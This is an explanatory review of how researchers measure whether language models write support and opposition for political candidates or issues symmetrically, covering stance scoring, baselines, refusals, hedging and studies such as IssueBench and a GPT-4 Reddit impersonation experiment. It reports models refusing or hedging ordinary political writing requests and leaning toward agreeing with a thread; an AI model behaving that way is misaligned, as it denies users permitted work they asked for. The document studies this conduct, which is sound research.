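# Asking language models to write for or against a candidate: why the two requests do not give mirror-image results

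## What would it mean for support and opposition to mirror each other?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to draft essays, speeches and social media posts, some of them political. A user may ask for a case supporting a candidate or one opposing the same candidate. These two requests mirror each other, but the model may carry out one more often than the other, argue it more forcefully, or add more caveats to it.

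Researchers who have measured the difference disagree about which request gets the weaker response. They disagree partly about what "weaker" means, which depends on the choice of texts to compare and the baseline to measure them against.

### One candidate, three prompts

Alder and Birch are the two candidates in an invented race for governor. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles Alder can send it three prompts that differ by a few words. The supporting prompt asks for a short post in favour of Alder's campaign, the opposing prompt asks for one against it, and the neutral prompt asks for one about it without naming a side.

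The model writes a post one word or word fragment at a time, estimating at each step which is likely to come next. Chance usually plays a part in each choice, so the same prompt sent twice gives two different posts, and a single post is poor evidence of how the model usually responds. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) collected ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones for every combination of model, language and topic, using a differently worded prompt for each passage.

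Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it follow requests. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has only learned to continue text, is likely to produce another question, perhaps about Germany. An instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further on requests paired with good responses, answers "Paris". A base model given the opposing prompt might just list more writing exercises, so the terms "comply" and "refuse" really apply only to instruction-tuned models.

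A human reader or, more often now, another model then gives each post a stance score. The scoring model's mistakes are a separate problem. A post that supports Alder scores +1, one that opposes Alder scores −1, and one that does neither scores 0.

Stance here means the position a text takes toward a named target, while sentiment means the text's emotional tone. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but against Trump. Another example, "I'm voting for Joe Biden", supports Biden with no emotional tone, and could come from an enthusiast or from someone who thinks he is the least bad option. A researcher who used sentiment scores to measure stance would misclassify both examples.

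A text can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. For example, people often oppose one politician by praising another. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, cite a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, from which readers can infer that its author is against Donald Trump. In their collection, 26.5% of the tweets against a target expressed an opinion about someone or something else, compared with 5.1% of the tweets in favour.

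The score of 0 also covers both posts that weigh Alder's merits and faults evenly and posts that give no clue about stance. Mohammad and colleagues offered their annotators both options, but the annotators chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the tweets, so the researchers merged the two into a single label, "neither". Merging them was harmless for tweets but may be less so for language models, which can write an evenly balanced post whenever prompted to.

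### Which texts to compare

With two candidates, Alder and Birch, there are four possible requests: for Alder, against Alder, for Birch, and against Birch. Studies compare different pairs of these requests but sometimes describe the results in the same words.

Comparing "for Alder" with "against Alder" keeps the candidate fixed and changes the side, so it is the right comparison for judging whether a model opposes a candidate as readily as it supports one.

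Comparing "against Alder" with "against Birch" tests for favouritism, because only the candidate changes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using a test set that matches fifty left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. The prompts ask the model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, and the two replies to the same request are scored as a pair.

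A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose its posts average +0.8 under supporting prompts and −0.3 under opposing ones, whichever candidate the prompt names. It treats Alder and Birch alike, but it supports much more fully than it opposes. Now suppose the averages are +0.9 and −0.3 for Alder but +0.3 and −0.9 for Birch. Support and opposition then balance exactly across the two candidates, at +0.6 and −0.6, but the model favours Alder.

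Comparing "against Alder" with "for Birch" changes the candidate and the side together. People who oppose Alder often don't support Birch, even in a two-person race, where a vote for Birch hurts Alder. Sobhani, Inkpen and Zhu (2017), in *A Dataset for Multi-Target Stance Detection*, had annotators label tweets from the 2016 US election for two candidates at once. Among the tweets about Trump and Clinton, 26.5% were against Trump. This group included 14.0% of the total that favoured Clinton, 9.0% that were against both candidates, and 3.5% that had no discernible position on Clinton. The dataset was built from tweets with hashtags for both candidates, so these are not shares of the electorate, but polls of the public show a similar pattern. Axios' *The dread election* (2024) reported a Pew Research finding that a quarter of Americans viewed both Biden and Trump unfavourably. Shepard, Kiley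 and Cerda (2026), in *Americans continue to view both the Republican and Democratic parties negatively*, found that a substantial share of the public dislikes both parties.

Scoring conventions can blur the distinction between opposing one candidate and supporting the other. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) acknowledges that a person can oppose Mitt Romney without supporting Obama, but explains that stance detection selects the more probable position. Under that rule, a text that attacks Romney may count as favourable to Obama, and a post that only attacks Alder could be scored +1 for Birch.

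Many policy questions have an organised opposite with its own name and its own positive case, so the "against" side of one issue is often the "for" side of another. Mohammad and colleagues note that if a researcher renamed the target "legalization of abortion" as "pro-life movement", a text in favour would become a text against. The relation between rival candidates such as Alder and Birch is looser, so findings about issues are only indirect evidence about candidates.

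### Zero or the neutral prompt

The rest of the arithmetic concerns only Alder. The average stance scores under the supporting, neutral and opposing prompts are m₊, m₀ and m₋. Each average lies between −1 and +1 and equals the share of posts for Alder minus the share against. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference of shares to place models and voters on one scale.

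An average score doesn't show how many posts were for or against a candidate. A score of 0 could mean that every post was noncommittal, or that half praised Alder and half attacked Alder. Küçük (2021), in *Stance Quantification*, proposes reporting the percentages of texts for, against and neither, from which anyone can calculate the average.

If support and opposition were exact mirror images around zero, m₋ would equal −m₊ and the two would cancel. The **gap from zero** measures how far they fail to cancel:

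gap from zero = m₊ + m₋

A positive value means that supporting posts sit further above zero than opposing posts sit below it. In that sense opposition is weaker.

The other natural starting point is what the model writes when nobody names a side. The supporting prompt moves the average by m₊ − m₀ and the opposing prompt moves it by m₋ − m₀. If the two moves are equal and opposite, they sum to zero. The **gap from baseline** is that sum:

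gap from baseline = (m₊ − m₀) + (m₋ − m₀) = m₊ + m₋ − 2m₀

A positive value means that the supporting prompt moved the average further than the opposing prompt did.

Here are invented results for Alder, as percentages of the replies to each prompt. Refusals score 0 for now.

| Prompt | For Alder | Against Alder | Neither | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 62 | 2 | 36 | 0 | m₊ = +0.60 |
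| Neutral | 25 | 5 | 70 | 0 | m₀ = +0.20 |
| Opposing | 5 | 45 | 10 | 40 | m₋ = −0.40 |

The gap from zero is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so opposition is weaker than support. For the same model, the gap from baseline is 0.20 − 2 × 0.20 = −0.20, so opposition is stronger. The word "against" moved the average 0.60 from the baseline, and the words "in favour of" moved it only 0.40.

The two measures differ by 2m₀. They agree when the neutral prompt averages zero, and they have opposite signs when the gap from zero falls between 0 and 2m₀. The midpoint between the supporting and opposing averages is +0.10 here, and the gap from zero is twice that midpoint. The gap from baseline is twice the amount by which the midpoint exceeds the neutral average, so it is negative when the neutral average is more favourable than the midpoint. Amayuelas and colleagues use a similar idea in their measure, which locates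 a model's neutral passages on an axis between its own passages for and against a position.

The gap from zero is more useful for judging what readers will see, because they see only the finished post and never the neutral one. To measure how strongly the instruction itself affects the model, the gap from baseline is better. But that gap depends on the neutral prompt being neutral, and a model asked for a post about a campaign may already write something that sounds like campaign material. It is also noisier, since any error in m₀ counts twice. With a hundred replies per prompt, the standard error in this example would be about 0.08 for the gap from zero and 0.13 for the gap from baseline, so the −0.20 could easily be chance.

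The scale's limits further complicate the comparison. Alder's neutral average of +0.20 leaves 0.80 of room above it and 1.20 below. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, call this room the "steering capacity" in each direction, and separate a model's lopsided starting point from any real resistance to being moved. In the invented example, the supporting prompt covers 0.40 of the 0.80 available and the opposing prompt covers 0.60 of the 1.20 available. Both cover half, so by this measure there is no asymmetry.

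*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, to account for the limits at 0% and 100%. In its worked example, a model chooses between saving young and old people. It picks the young 60% of the time with no cue, 80% with a cue toward the young and 55% with a cue toward the old. The cues shift the rate by 20 and 5 percentage points, or by 0.98 and 0.20 in log-odds. The asymmetry is the difference between the two log-odds shifts. A move from 90% to 95% is larger in log-odds than one from 50% to 55%, which seems right because there is less room to rise near 100%.

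Whatever the unit, the design needs the neutral, support and opposition prompts. A model whose neutral posts about Alder average zero could score +0.8 when asked for support and only −0.3 when asked for opposition. A researcher who sent only the neutral prompt would call that model impartial.

### Refusals and replies that take no side

The invented model refused 40% of the opposing requests and none of the others. Scoring those refusals as 0 was one choice, but dropping them is also common, as is dropping every reply that takes no side.

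| Treatment | m₊ | m₀ | m₋ | Gap from zero | Gap from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score refusals as 0 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Drop refusals | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| Drop refusals and "neither" | +0.94 | +0.67 | −0.80 | +0.14 | −1.20 |

For the same replies, the gap from zero goes from positive to slightly negative and back to positive. The gap from baseline stays negative but grows sixfold.

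Including refusals in the average shows what a user gets on asking, while dropping them shows only how far the text goes when the model does write. Both measures are legitimate, but readers can mistake the second for the first. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes an evaluation that removes refusals before scoring. It discards a response if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able" anywhere, or if it has fewer than 50 characters. When the prompt asks for opposition, this rule would also discard a post that begins "I cannot vote for Alder", even though the post does what the user asked.

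Dropping refusals from only one side can also mean comparing averages over different kinds of requests. If the model refused the harshest opposing requests, such as those for attack advertisements, and accepted the mild ones, the opposing average would cover only mild requests while the supporting average covered all of them. Dropping the supporting counterpart of every refused request fixes this. Suppose the supporting versions of those 40 requests produced 38 posts for Alder and two that took no side. Without them, m₊ falls to +0.37 and the gap from zero becomes −0.30.

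*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, matches its pairs this way. It counts full, partial and one-sided refusals separately, and recomputes its bias index on the pairs where neither response refuses or rejects the premise. Amayuelas and colleagues apply two filters for refusals. The looser one removes a language-topic combination only for the model that refused, and the stricter one removes it for every model.

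Timoneda instead treats refusal as an outcome, measuring whether a system engages separately from what position it takes. For Alder, that would mean reporting that the model wrote a post for 100% of supporting requests and 60% of opposing ones, and that the supporting posts averaged +0.60 and the opposing posts −0.67. This is the better practice, though it takes four numbers instead of one, because readers cannot use a single number to distinguish a model that writes weak criticism from one that writes harsh criticism but often declines.

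Even so, someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. Timoneda counts answers that take no position as refusals, while a three-way stance score records them as neutral, with a value of 0. For writing requests, how to classify such an answer depends on the prompt. An even-handed post about Alder is a good response to the neutral prompt but fails to do what the opposing prompt asked.

### Strength, hedging and two ways of naming a side

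Direction is which side a text takes, and frequency is how often texts take the requested side (62% for support and 45% for opposition in the example). A score of +1, 0 or −1 captures only these two properties. "Alder would do a decent job" and "Alder is the best governor this state could hope for" both score +1, though they differ in strength. "Alder would be a disaster, although the schools plan has merit" is both strong and hedged, because it includes an unrequested point in Alder's favor.

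Röttger and colleagues use a finer scale, labeling each text as only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, or only against, with a separate label for refusals. "Mostly" means the text takes one side but briefly mentions the other. The scale captures hedging well, but a tepid post with no caveats gets the same label as a glowing one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* likewise lists one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals as separate kinds of bias.

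Hedging can change the results as much as refusals do. Suppose 30 of the 45 posts against Alder are hedged, no other posts are, and a hedged post counts as half. With refusals back at 0, m₋ moves from −0.40 to −0.25. The gap from zero grows to +0.35, and the gap from baseline nearly closes, at −0.05.

Finally, prompts can tell a model which side to take in different ways. A direct writing request states the side, as the Alder prompts do and as Röttger and colleagues do when they ask for texts about "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". An impersonation prompt gives the model a person's past comments and asks it to reply as that person would. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) uses this method to have GPT-4 pose as Reddit users for or against a candidate, and its neutral prompt leaves out the past comments. A 0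 means something different in the two designs. A model that answers "write a post against Alder" with a noncommittal post has not done the task, but a model posing as someone who dislikes Alder may have done it well with a comment on another subject, because people who dislike a politician do not mention it every time they speak.

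## Does a model posing as an opponent oppose as readily as a supporter supports?

The main evidence that a language model opposes a candidate less readily than it supports one comes from the impersonation experiment by Cirulli and colleagues. GPT-4 backed the candidate in more than half of its comments when posing as a supporter, but went against the candidate in fewer than 30% when posing as an opponent. However, every simulated opponent was posting in a forum for the candidate's fans, so the result could come from the model's tendency to avoid criticising politicians or from a tendency to avoid contradicting the people it replies to.

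### Writing the missing comment

Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. A user starts a thread with a post, and other users comment on it or reply to each other. The experiment used two subreddits from the 2016 US presidential election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, which each existed to support its candidate.

Cirulli and colleagues picked users who had commented in the same subreddit in both 2015 and 2016. They cut off a 2016 thread just before a comment by one of these users and asked the model to write the missing comment. The sample had 5,220 missing comments by 100 users in r/HillaryClinton and 5,488 by 387 users in r/The_Donald.

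The prompt describes the task as a role game. It gives the thread up to the missing comment, names the user, and asks for a reply as that user would write it. The wording never mentions the subreddit, so the model has to infer the forum's leaning from the thread itself. The four conditions differ in what the model learns about the user:

- no history at all, which makes this the neutral prompt
- the user's real comments from 2015, each with the post or comment it answered
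- one invented comment supporting the forum's candidate
- one invented comment opposing the forum's candidate

None of these prompts tells the model to support or oppose anyone. To write an opposing comment, the model has to infer the user's side from their history and then predict that they would express it in this thread.

The researchers ran each condition five times, the most their access to the model allowed, and averaged the results. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters each choice of word, to zero. The five runs should therefore be nearly identical, so almost all the variety in the data comes from the threads. For real histories, temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 gave similar results. GPT-4 also labelled each comment as for the candidate, neutral or against, and labelled it separately for tone and for violent language.

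### What the model wrote

| History in the prompt | r/HillaryClinton | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly neutral, 0.6% against Clinton | Mostly neutral, 1.8% against Trump |
| Real comments from 2015 | More support, almost nothing against | More support, almost nothing against |
| Invented supporting comment | Over half for Clinton | Over half for Trump |
| Invented opposing comment | Under 30% against Clinton | Under 30% against Trump |

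If the supporting history produced almost no opposing comments, the gap from zero is above +0.20 on these figures, so opposition was weaker than support. The gap from baseline is less certain because the comments leaned slightly toward the forum's candidate even with no history. If those no-history comments averaged only +0.10, a gap of +0.20 from zero would disappear when measured from baseline.

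Opposition may even have moved further than support when measured in log-odds. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit the reported pattern, that supporting comments rose from 10% to 55% and opposing comments from 1% to 25%. The log-odds would rise by 2.4 for support and by 3.5 for opposition, which is larger because opposing comments started near zero.

It is also unclear how often a convincing opponent should oppose the candidate. The real comments that the researchers removed from the threads were mostly neutral about the candidates, even though the posts and the users' histories clearly favored the forum's side. A simulated supporter who backs the candidate in over half of all comments may therefore be too supportive, and an opponent who objects in a quarter of them may be more realistic. The experiment has no sample of known opponents for comparison, so the gap could reflect too much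 support as easily as too little opposition.

The real-history condition raises the same problem. GPT-4 labelled 22.3% of the histories in r/The_Donald and 11.0% of those in r/HillaryClinton as against the forum's own candidate, yet the comments it wrote for these users contained almost no dissent. Cirulli and colleagues count this among their main findings. But someone who mocked Trump in 2015 and was still commenting in r/The_Donald during the 2016 campaign may have come to support him by then. A fair test would compare the generated comments with those same users' real 2016 comments. The supplement sorts the generated comments by the leaning of the user's history, but not the real ones.

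In that breakdown, users with a supporting history got more supporting comments than users with a neutral one, but users with an opposing history rarely got opposing comments.

The invented opposing comment, by contrast, clearly changed what the model wrote, though often not into opposition. The researchers averaged each simulated user's comments into a single point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then trained a simple classifier to tell which condition each point came from. It correctly identified 86% of the users with an opposing history in r/The_Donald and 88% in r/HillaryClinton, compared with 82% and 76% of those with a supporting history. Sentences were also longer under the opposing history, by an average of more than four words or word fragments in r/The_Donald and just over one in r/HillaryClinton. Some of the difference may come from vocabulary borrowed from the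 sample comment, which was the same for every simulated opponent in a forum.

### Trump and Clinton compared

Results were broadly similar in r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, and Cirulli and colleagues found no strong or systematic partisan bias. When given no history, the model dissented slightly more in r/The_Donald, which they attribute to more posts there opposing the forum's own candidate.

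The supplement finds a clearer difference by averaging the labels of each user's comments and examining the spread of those averages, instead of scoring comments individually. With an opposing history, the simulated users in r/The_Donald moved further toward opposition than those in r/HillaryClinton. In the other conditions, the generated comments were somewhat more favourable to the candidate than the real ones, and this shift was also larger in r/The_Donald.

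Cirulli and colleagues note that this is compatible with their main result, which counts individual comments rather than users. The two counts can differ because users who comment more have more weight in a count of comments. Suppose nine users each write one opposing comment and a tenth writes 91 comments, none opposing. Only 9% of the comments are opposing, but 90% of the users are opponents. The sample has about 52 comments per user in r/HillaryClinton and 14 in r/The_Donald, so the two counts could differ in this way.

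The comment count is the better measure of whether a model opposes as readily as it supports, because each comment is one attempt at the task. The user averages are more useful for judging whether a simulated person comes across as an opponent overall.

Tone followed a different pattern from stance. With no history, a real history or a supporting history, the comments in r/The_Donald were more negative in tone than those in r/HillaryClinton. With an opposing history, the r/HillaryClinton comments were more negative, even though the Trump users had moved further toward opposition. The wording of the invented comments may explain this reversal. The one against Clinton attacks her for scandals, dishonesty and corruption, while the one against Trump replies to a plea for unity and complains that he divides people. A model copying the comment against Trump could easily oppose him in a conciliatory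 tone.

Violent language appeared in about 1% of comments or less in every condition. A user who wanted vicious attacks on a candidate would not have got them from this setup, but we can infer little from this about ordinary criticism.

### Opposing the candidate or contradicting the forum

In r/The_Donald, a comment against Trump both opposes a candidate and disagrees with most of the people in the thread, while a comment for Trump does neither. The experiment tested only these two of the four possible combinations, so its results can't separate the effect of opposing a candidate from the effect of disagreeing with the thread.

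| Invented history | In r/The_Donald | In r/HillaryClinton |
|---|---|---|
| For Trump | Agrees with the forum: over half for Trump | Disagrees with the forum: not tested |
| Against Trump | Disagrees with the forum: under 30% against Trump | Agrees with the forum: not tested |

The table for Clinton has the same two gaps. If the model mainly avoids contradicting a thread, an anti-Trump user in r/HillaryClinton should attack Trump freely, and a pro-Trump user there should say little. If it mainly avoids criticising politicians, the anti-Trump user should criticise Trump only weakly in both forums. The model may also do both.

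The breakdown by opening post is the closest the experiment comes to filling the missing cells. Some posts opposed the forum's candidate, and a model that simply agreed with its surroundings should have written opposing comments beneath them. The model tested rarely did, though supporting posts did raise the share of supporting comments. This is evidence against explaining the results by agreement alone, but it is thin, because a hostile post in a fan forum is often there for people to mock, and the comments between the post and the reply the model had to supply may all have defended the candidate.

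Longer prompts, however, gave comments that leaned slightly more toward the forum's candidate, especially in r/HillaryClinton. This weakly supports the agreement account, because a longer prompt usually contains more of the thread, and so more text from the candidate's supporters. But it may also contain a longer user history, and length could have some effect of its own.

In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a thread can influence a simulated user's stance. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama and hid one participant's last message in each. A language model then predicted whether that person was for, neutral toward or against the AI model under discussion. In the original conversations, about 78% of its predictions matched the label it gave when it could see the hidden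 message.

The researchers then rewrote only the last message written by someone other than the user. Adding arguments favourable to the AI model moved the user's predicted stance toward support by 44.8% on the study's measure of average shift. A plain paraphrase moved it by 4% in the opposite direction.

Some movement is reasonable, since people do respond to arguments. But an effect this large from one message by another person suggests that a thread full of Trump supporters could easily weaken a simulated opponent's opposition. Zhang and colleagues had the model predict labels, not write comments. Their added arguments also all favored support, so the study doesn't show whether hostile arguments have as large an effect. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) hints at the same effect in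 a real forum. It found that r/politics comments with signs of AI assistance shifted toward the stance of the post they answered.

### Four invented comments

The supporting and opposing conditions use four short texts, one for and one against each candidate. Thousands of threads make the percentages precise for those texts, but they don't show what other supporting or opposing texts would have produced. If the comment against Clinton was a poor cue, that alone would have made the model look reluctant to oppose her. Amayuelas and colleagues used ten differently worded prompts for each position, so they could at least average over the effects of wording.

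The history is also only a single comment, which is short compared with a whole thread. If the thread influences the model more than the history does, a fan forum would move both the simulated supporter and the simulated opponent toward the candidate. That would raise the supporting score and lower the opposing one, widening the gap.

The threads are from 2016, before Trump had held any office. Yet the supporter says "we need Trump back" and praises the economy under him, while the opponent complains about "his entire time in office" and warns against electing him again. A model that detected the mismatch might have played down the history and written something noncommittal.

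Both Trump comments contain the error, so it should have weakened both sides, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the Clinton pair, only the supporting comment may have a dating error. It says she "should've been president in the first place", which is odd in early 2016 unless it refers to her defeat in 2008. If wrong dates mattered much, opposition to Clinton should have been strong relative to support. It stayed under 30%, so the error cannot explain the gap in her forum.

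Each invented comment came with a post it supposedly answered, and the Trump pair is uneven here too. The supporter answers a call for a leader who cares about all Americans, "not just their base". The opponent answers a call to move past anger and division, and opposes Trump by agreeing with it. A model that copied the user's habit of agreeing as well as the user's politics would have written supportive replies in r/The_Donald, which would have made opposition look weaker than it was.

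However, both Clinton comments reply to the same post, and the gap appeared there too. The user averages also showed more opposition in the Trump forum, where the mismatch should have reduced it. The mismatch may have changed the size of the Trump result, but it is unlikely to have created the gap.

The remaining serious weaknesses are the forum and the reliance on single comments, but neither shows that the gap is false. GPT-4 produced fewer opposing comments than supporting ones in both forums, and anyone who had tried to plant critics there with these prompts would have run into the difference. However, the experiment cannot support the broader claim that the model resists criticising candidates. Cirulli and colleagues write mostly of consensus and dissent, which describes their design better, and suggest that training for helpfulness or the extra work of building an objection may explain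 the gap.

### Later models in similar roles

The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023 that is now several generations old. None of the later studies discussed here repeats the experiment by giving one model matched supporting and opposing histories for the same candidate. They do test whether models in other roles have the same difficulty with dissent, but their results conflict.

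Two studies of simulated forums agree with the Reddit result. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared real Reddit discussions with generated ones often remarked that the artificial users agreed with each other too much. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreated a technology forum from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. It reports that standard models trained to be helpful and inoffensive tend toward politeness and consensus, and so simulate real disputes poorly. Both findings are about agreement between users, so they don't show how a simulated user would treat a politician whom everyone in the thread dislikes.

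Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in a study of the 2024 US election, *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*. They used six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families to simulate 1,186 real X users replying to the same political tweets those users had answered. One prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. The other gave the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets, but no score.

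With the score alone, the models often gave neutral replies or took the wrong side. With the tweets, they became more partisan than the people they imitated. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users took the Republican side about 45% of the time with the score and 95% with the tweets. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and Google's models exceeded that rate when given the tweets.

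A richer history can't explain the difference, because the real-history condition on Reddit supplied a user's comments from a whole year. The setting is a more likely reason. On X, Democrats and Republicans reply to the same tweets, so a partisan reply does not automatically contradict everyone present. The models are also newer and from other companies, and the study changed too many things at once for us to tell which mattered.

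It measures party leaning, which doesn't separate praise for one's own candidate from attacks on the other. A model could score as a loyal Republican without ever criticising Kamala Harris. In DeepSeek's replies, supportive hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often as in real tweets, while the hostile hashtags #kamalaistheproblem and #oldmantrump appeared slightly less often. These few examples aren't a test, but they fit the idea that models exaggerate support more than attack.

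Models given an explicit side can also show the opposite gap, criticizing more readily than they support. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) examined three models assessing political statements, one as a critic, one as a balanced judge and one as a charitable reader who looks for what is right in the statement. Over 30 English statements with five runs each, the critic's text matched its role 80% of the time and the charitable reader's only 10%. Nearly half of the charitable reader's texts were critical, and most of the rest were balanced.

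Different models played the two roles, though, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the charitable reader. The choice of model clearly matters, because in a later comparison Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time and Claude 39%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Mistral Large also did the classifying.

The charitable reader also had to let fact-checks override its role. Dietrich rewrote the prompt to ask for the valid core of a statement even when the fact-check went against it. Claude then stayed charitable in all 44 texts where it rated the statement as verified or largely plausible, in 18 of 35 where it rated it as opinion or unverifiable, and in none of the 71 where it judged the facts selectively distorted. Conversely, the critic sometimes defended well-supported statements. Which role fails therefore depends heavily on which factual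 claims the researcher picks. A fact-check can rarely settle a preference between two candidates, so the result applies only partly to elections.

The newest study, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), used ordinary conversations in which an AI assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Models from 2025 and 2026 played the user and wrote the next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's view.

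| Who writes the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five models pushed back more than real people did. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, and another language model judged what counted as pushback, but the differences are large enough to rule out the idea that simulated users are generally unable to disagree.

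The models also differed in what they objected to. Sonnet and Opus, like real users, objected more often when the assistant challenged a belief than when it endorsed one. Luna objected equally often in both cases, and its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judging model considered wrong, Luna disputed the endorsement 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation about black holes, the real user repeated a mistaken argument that the assistant had just accepted, while Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument fails. Luna dropped the role to object, the reverse of what GPT-4 did with its opponents on Reddit. However, these users were disagreeing with an assistant in private, and Huang did not test opposition to a candidate in front of a crowd of the candidate's supporters.

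## Does the gap persist when the request states the side outright?

When the prompt names the side, the gap mostly reverses. Language models then write against a proposal about as reliably as they write for it, and usually slightly more so. Two large studies using the same method found this, one with English prompts about 212 political issues and the other with Swedish prompts about election proposals. Most of the gap in the English study may come from topics such as murder and fascism, which models are unlikely to praise, but this explains the Swedish result much less well. Neither study asked for text about a candidate.

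### From real messages to test prompts

The English study is IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues built from messages that people had typed into chatbots. They started with 1.77 million opening messages and used keyword filters and GPT-4 to select about 32,000 that touched on politics. They then used software to cluster these by subject, discarded clusters that were spam, very toxic, or similar only in format, and wrote one issue for each remaining cluster. The 212 issues range from the legalization of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

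Each issue comes in three wordings. The neutral one only names the issue, as in "capitalism", while the positive and negative ones add a phrase such as "being good" or "being a bad idea".

The rest of the prompt comes from a template. About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each with a blank, deleted anything that took a side, and kept the spelling mistakes. One person wanted a "positive poeem" about Trump's indictment, which became the template "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". So people do send chatbots direct requests about politicians, but the templates deliberately leave out the politician and the side.

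The main experiments used 1,000 of the 3,916 templates. Combined with 212 issues and three wordings, these produced 636,000 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, then gave every text one of the six labels described earlier, which run from "only for" to "only against" and include refusal. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. For each of the eight models, an issue counts toward a label if at least half of that model's texts on the issue received it.

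### More issues opposed than supported

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini took the requested side on 167 issues when the prompt was positive and on 197 when it was negative. Six of the eight models complied on more issues when the prompt was negative. The exceptions, the two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, were close to even. The published version of April 2026 added DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 mini, which also complied on more issues when the prompt was negative.

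| Model | For, under positive prompts | Of these, hedged | Against, under negative prompts | Of these, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 46 | 167 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 139 | 58 | 163 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 122 | 42 | 128 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 133 | 50 | 147 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 138 | 53 | 152 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 127 | 75 | 123 | 57 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 135 | 68 | 132 | 49 |
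| DeepSeek v3 | 148 | 98 | 172 | 28 |
| Grok 3 mini | 147 | 105 | 150 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 167 | 77 | 197 | 86 |

Models differ in which side they hedge more. GPT-4o-mini hedged on 77 issues when writing in favour and 86 when writing against, a little under half of the issues it complied on in each direction. The Qwen models also hedged their opposition more, while the other six hedged their support more. DeepSeek hedged on two-thirds of the issues it supported but only one-sixth of those it opposed, so a user who wanted one-sided text from it would usually have got it only when asking for criticism.

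The counting rule can understate how often a model complied. Suppose a model asked to support an issue writes 45% of its texts wholly in favour, 45% mostly in favour and 10% neutral. It has complied 90% of the time, but no single label reaches half, so the issue is left out of the table. GPT-4o-mini had 33 issues without a majority label under positive prompts and 15 under negative ones. If it had complied on all of them, its totals would be 200 and 212, and the gap would shrink from 30 issues to 12.

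Counting only clear failures is safer, meaning issues where at least half the texts received the same failing label (refusal, neutral, or wrong side). By that count, the OLMo exceptions disappear. All ten models failed on more issues when the prompt was positive (3 to 24) than when it was negative (0 to 4). Of the 12 issues GPT-4o-mini failed on, it refused five, treated six neutrally, and mostly argued against one that the prompt asked it to support.

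### Topics that nobody praises

Of the 212 issues, 25 are about crime or hateful ideology, such as murder, domestic violence, white supremacy and fascism. Röttger and colleagues say that we may want models to be consistently negative about these. A model that condemns murder but refuses to praise it adds one to the negative total and nothing to the positive one, and we can infer very little from that about how it treats ordinary political disagreement.

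No model had more than 24 clear failures, so these 25 issues could account for all of them in every model. They could also account for the whole difference in compliance for six of the eight models that complied more in the negative direction. The exceptions are GPT-4o-mini, with a difference of 30, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 39.

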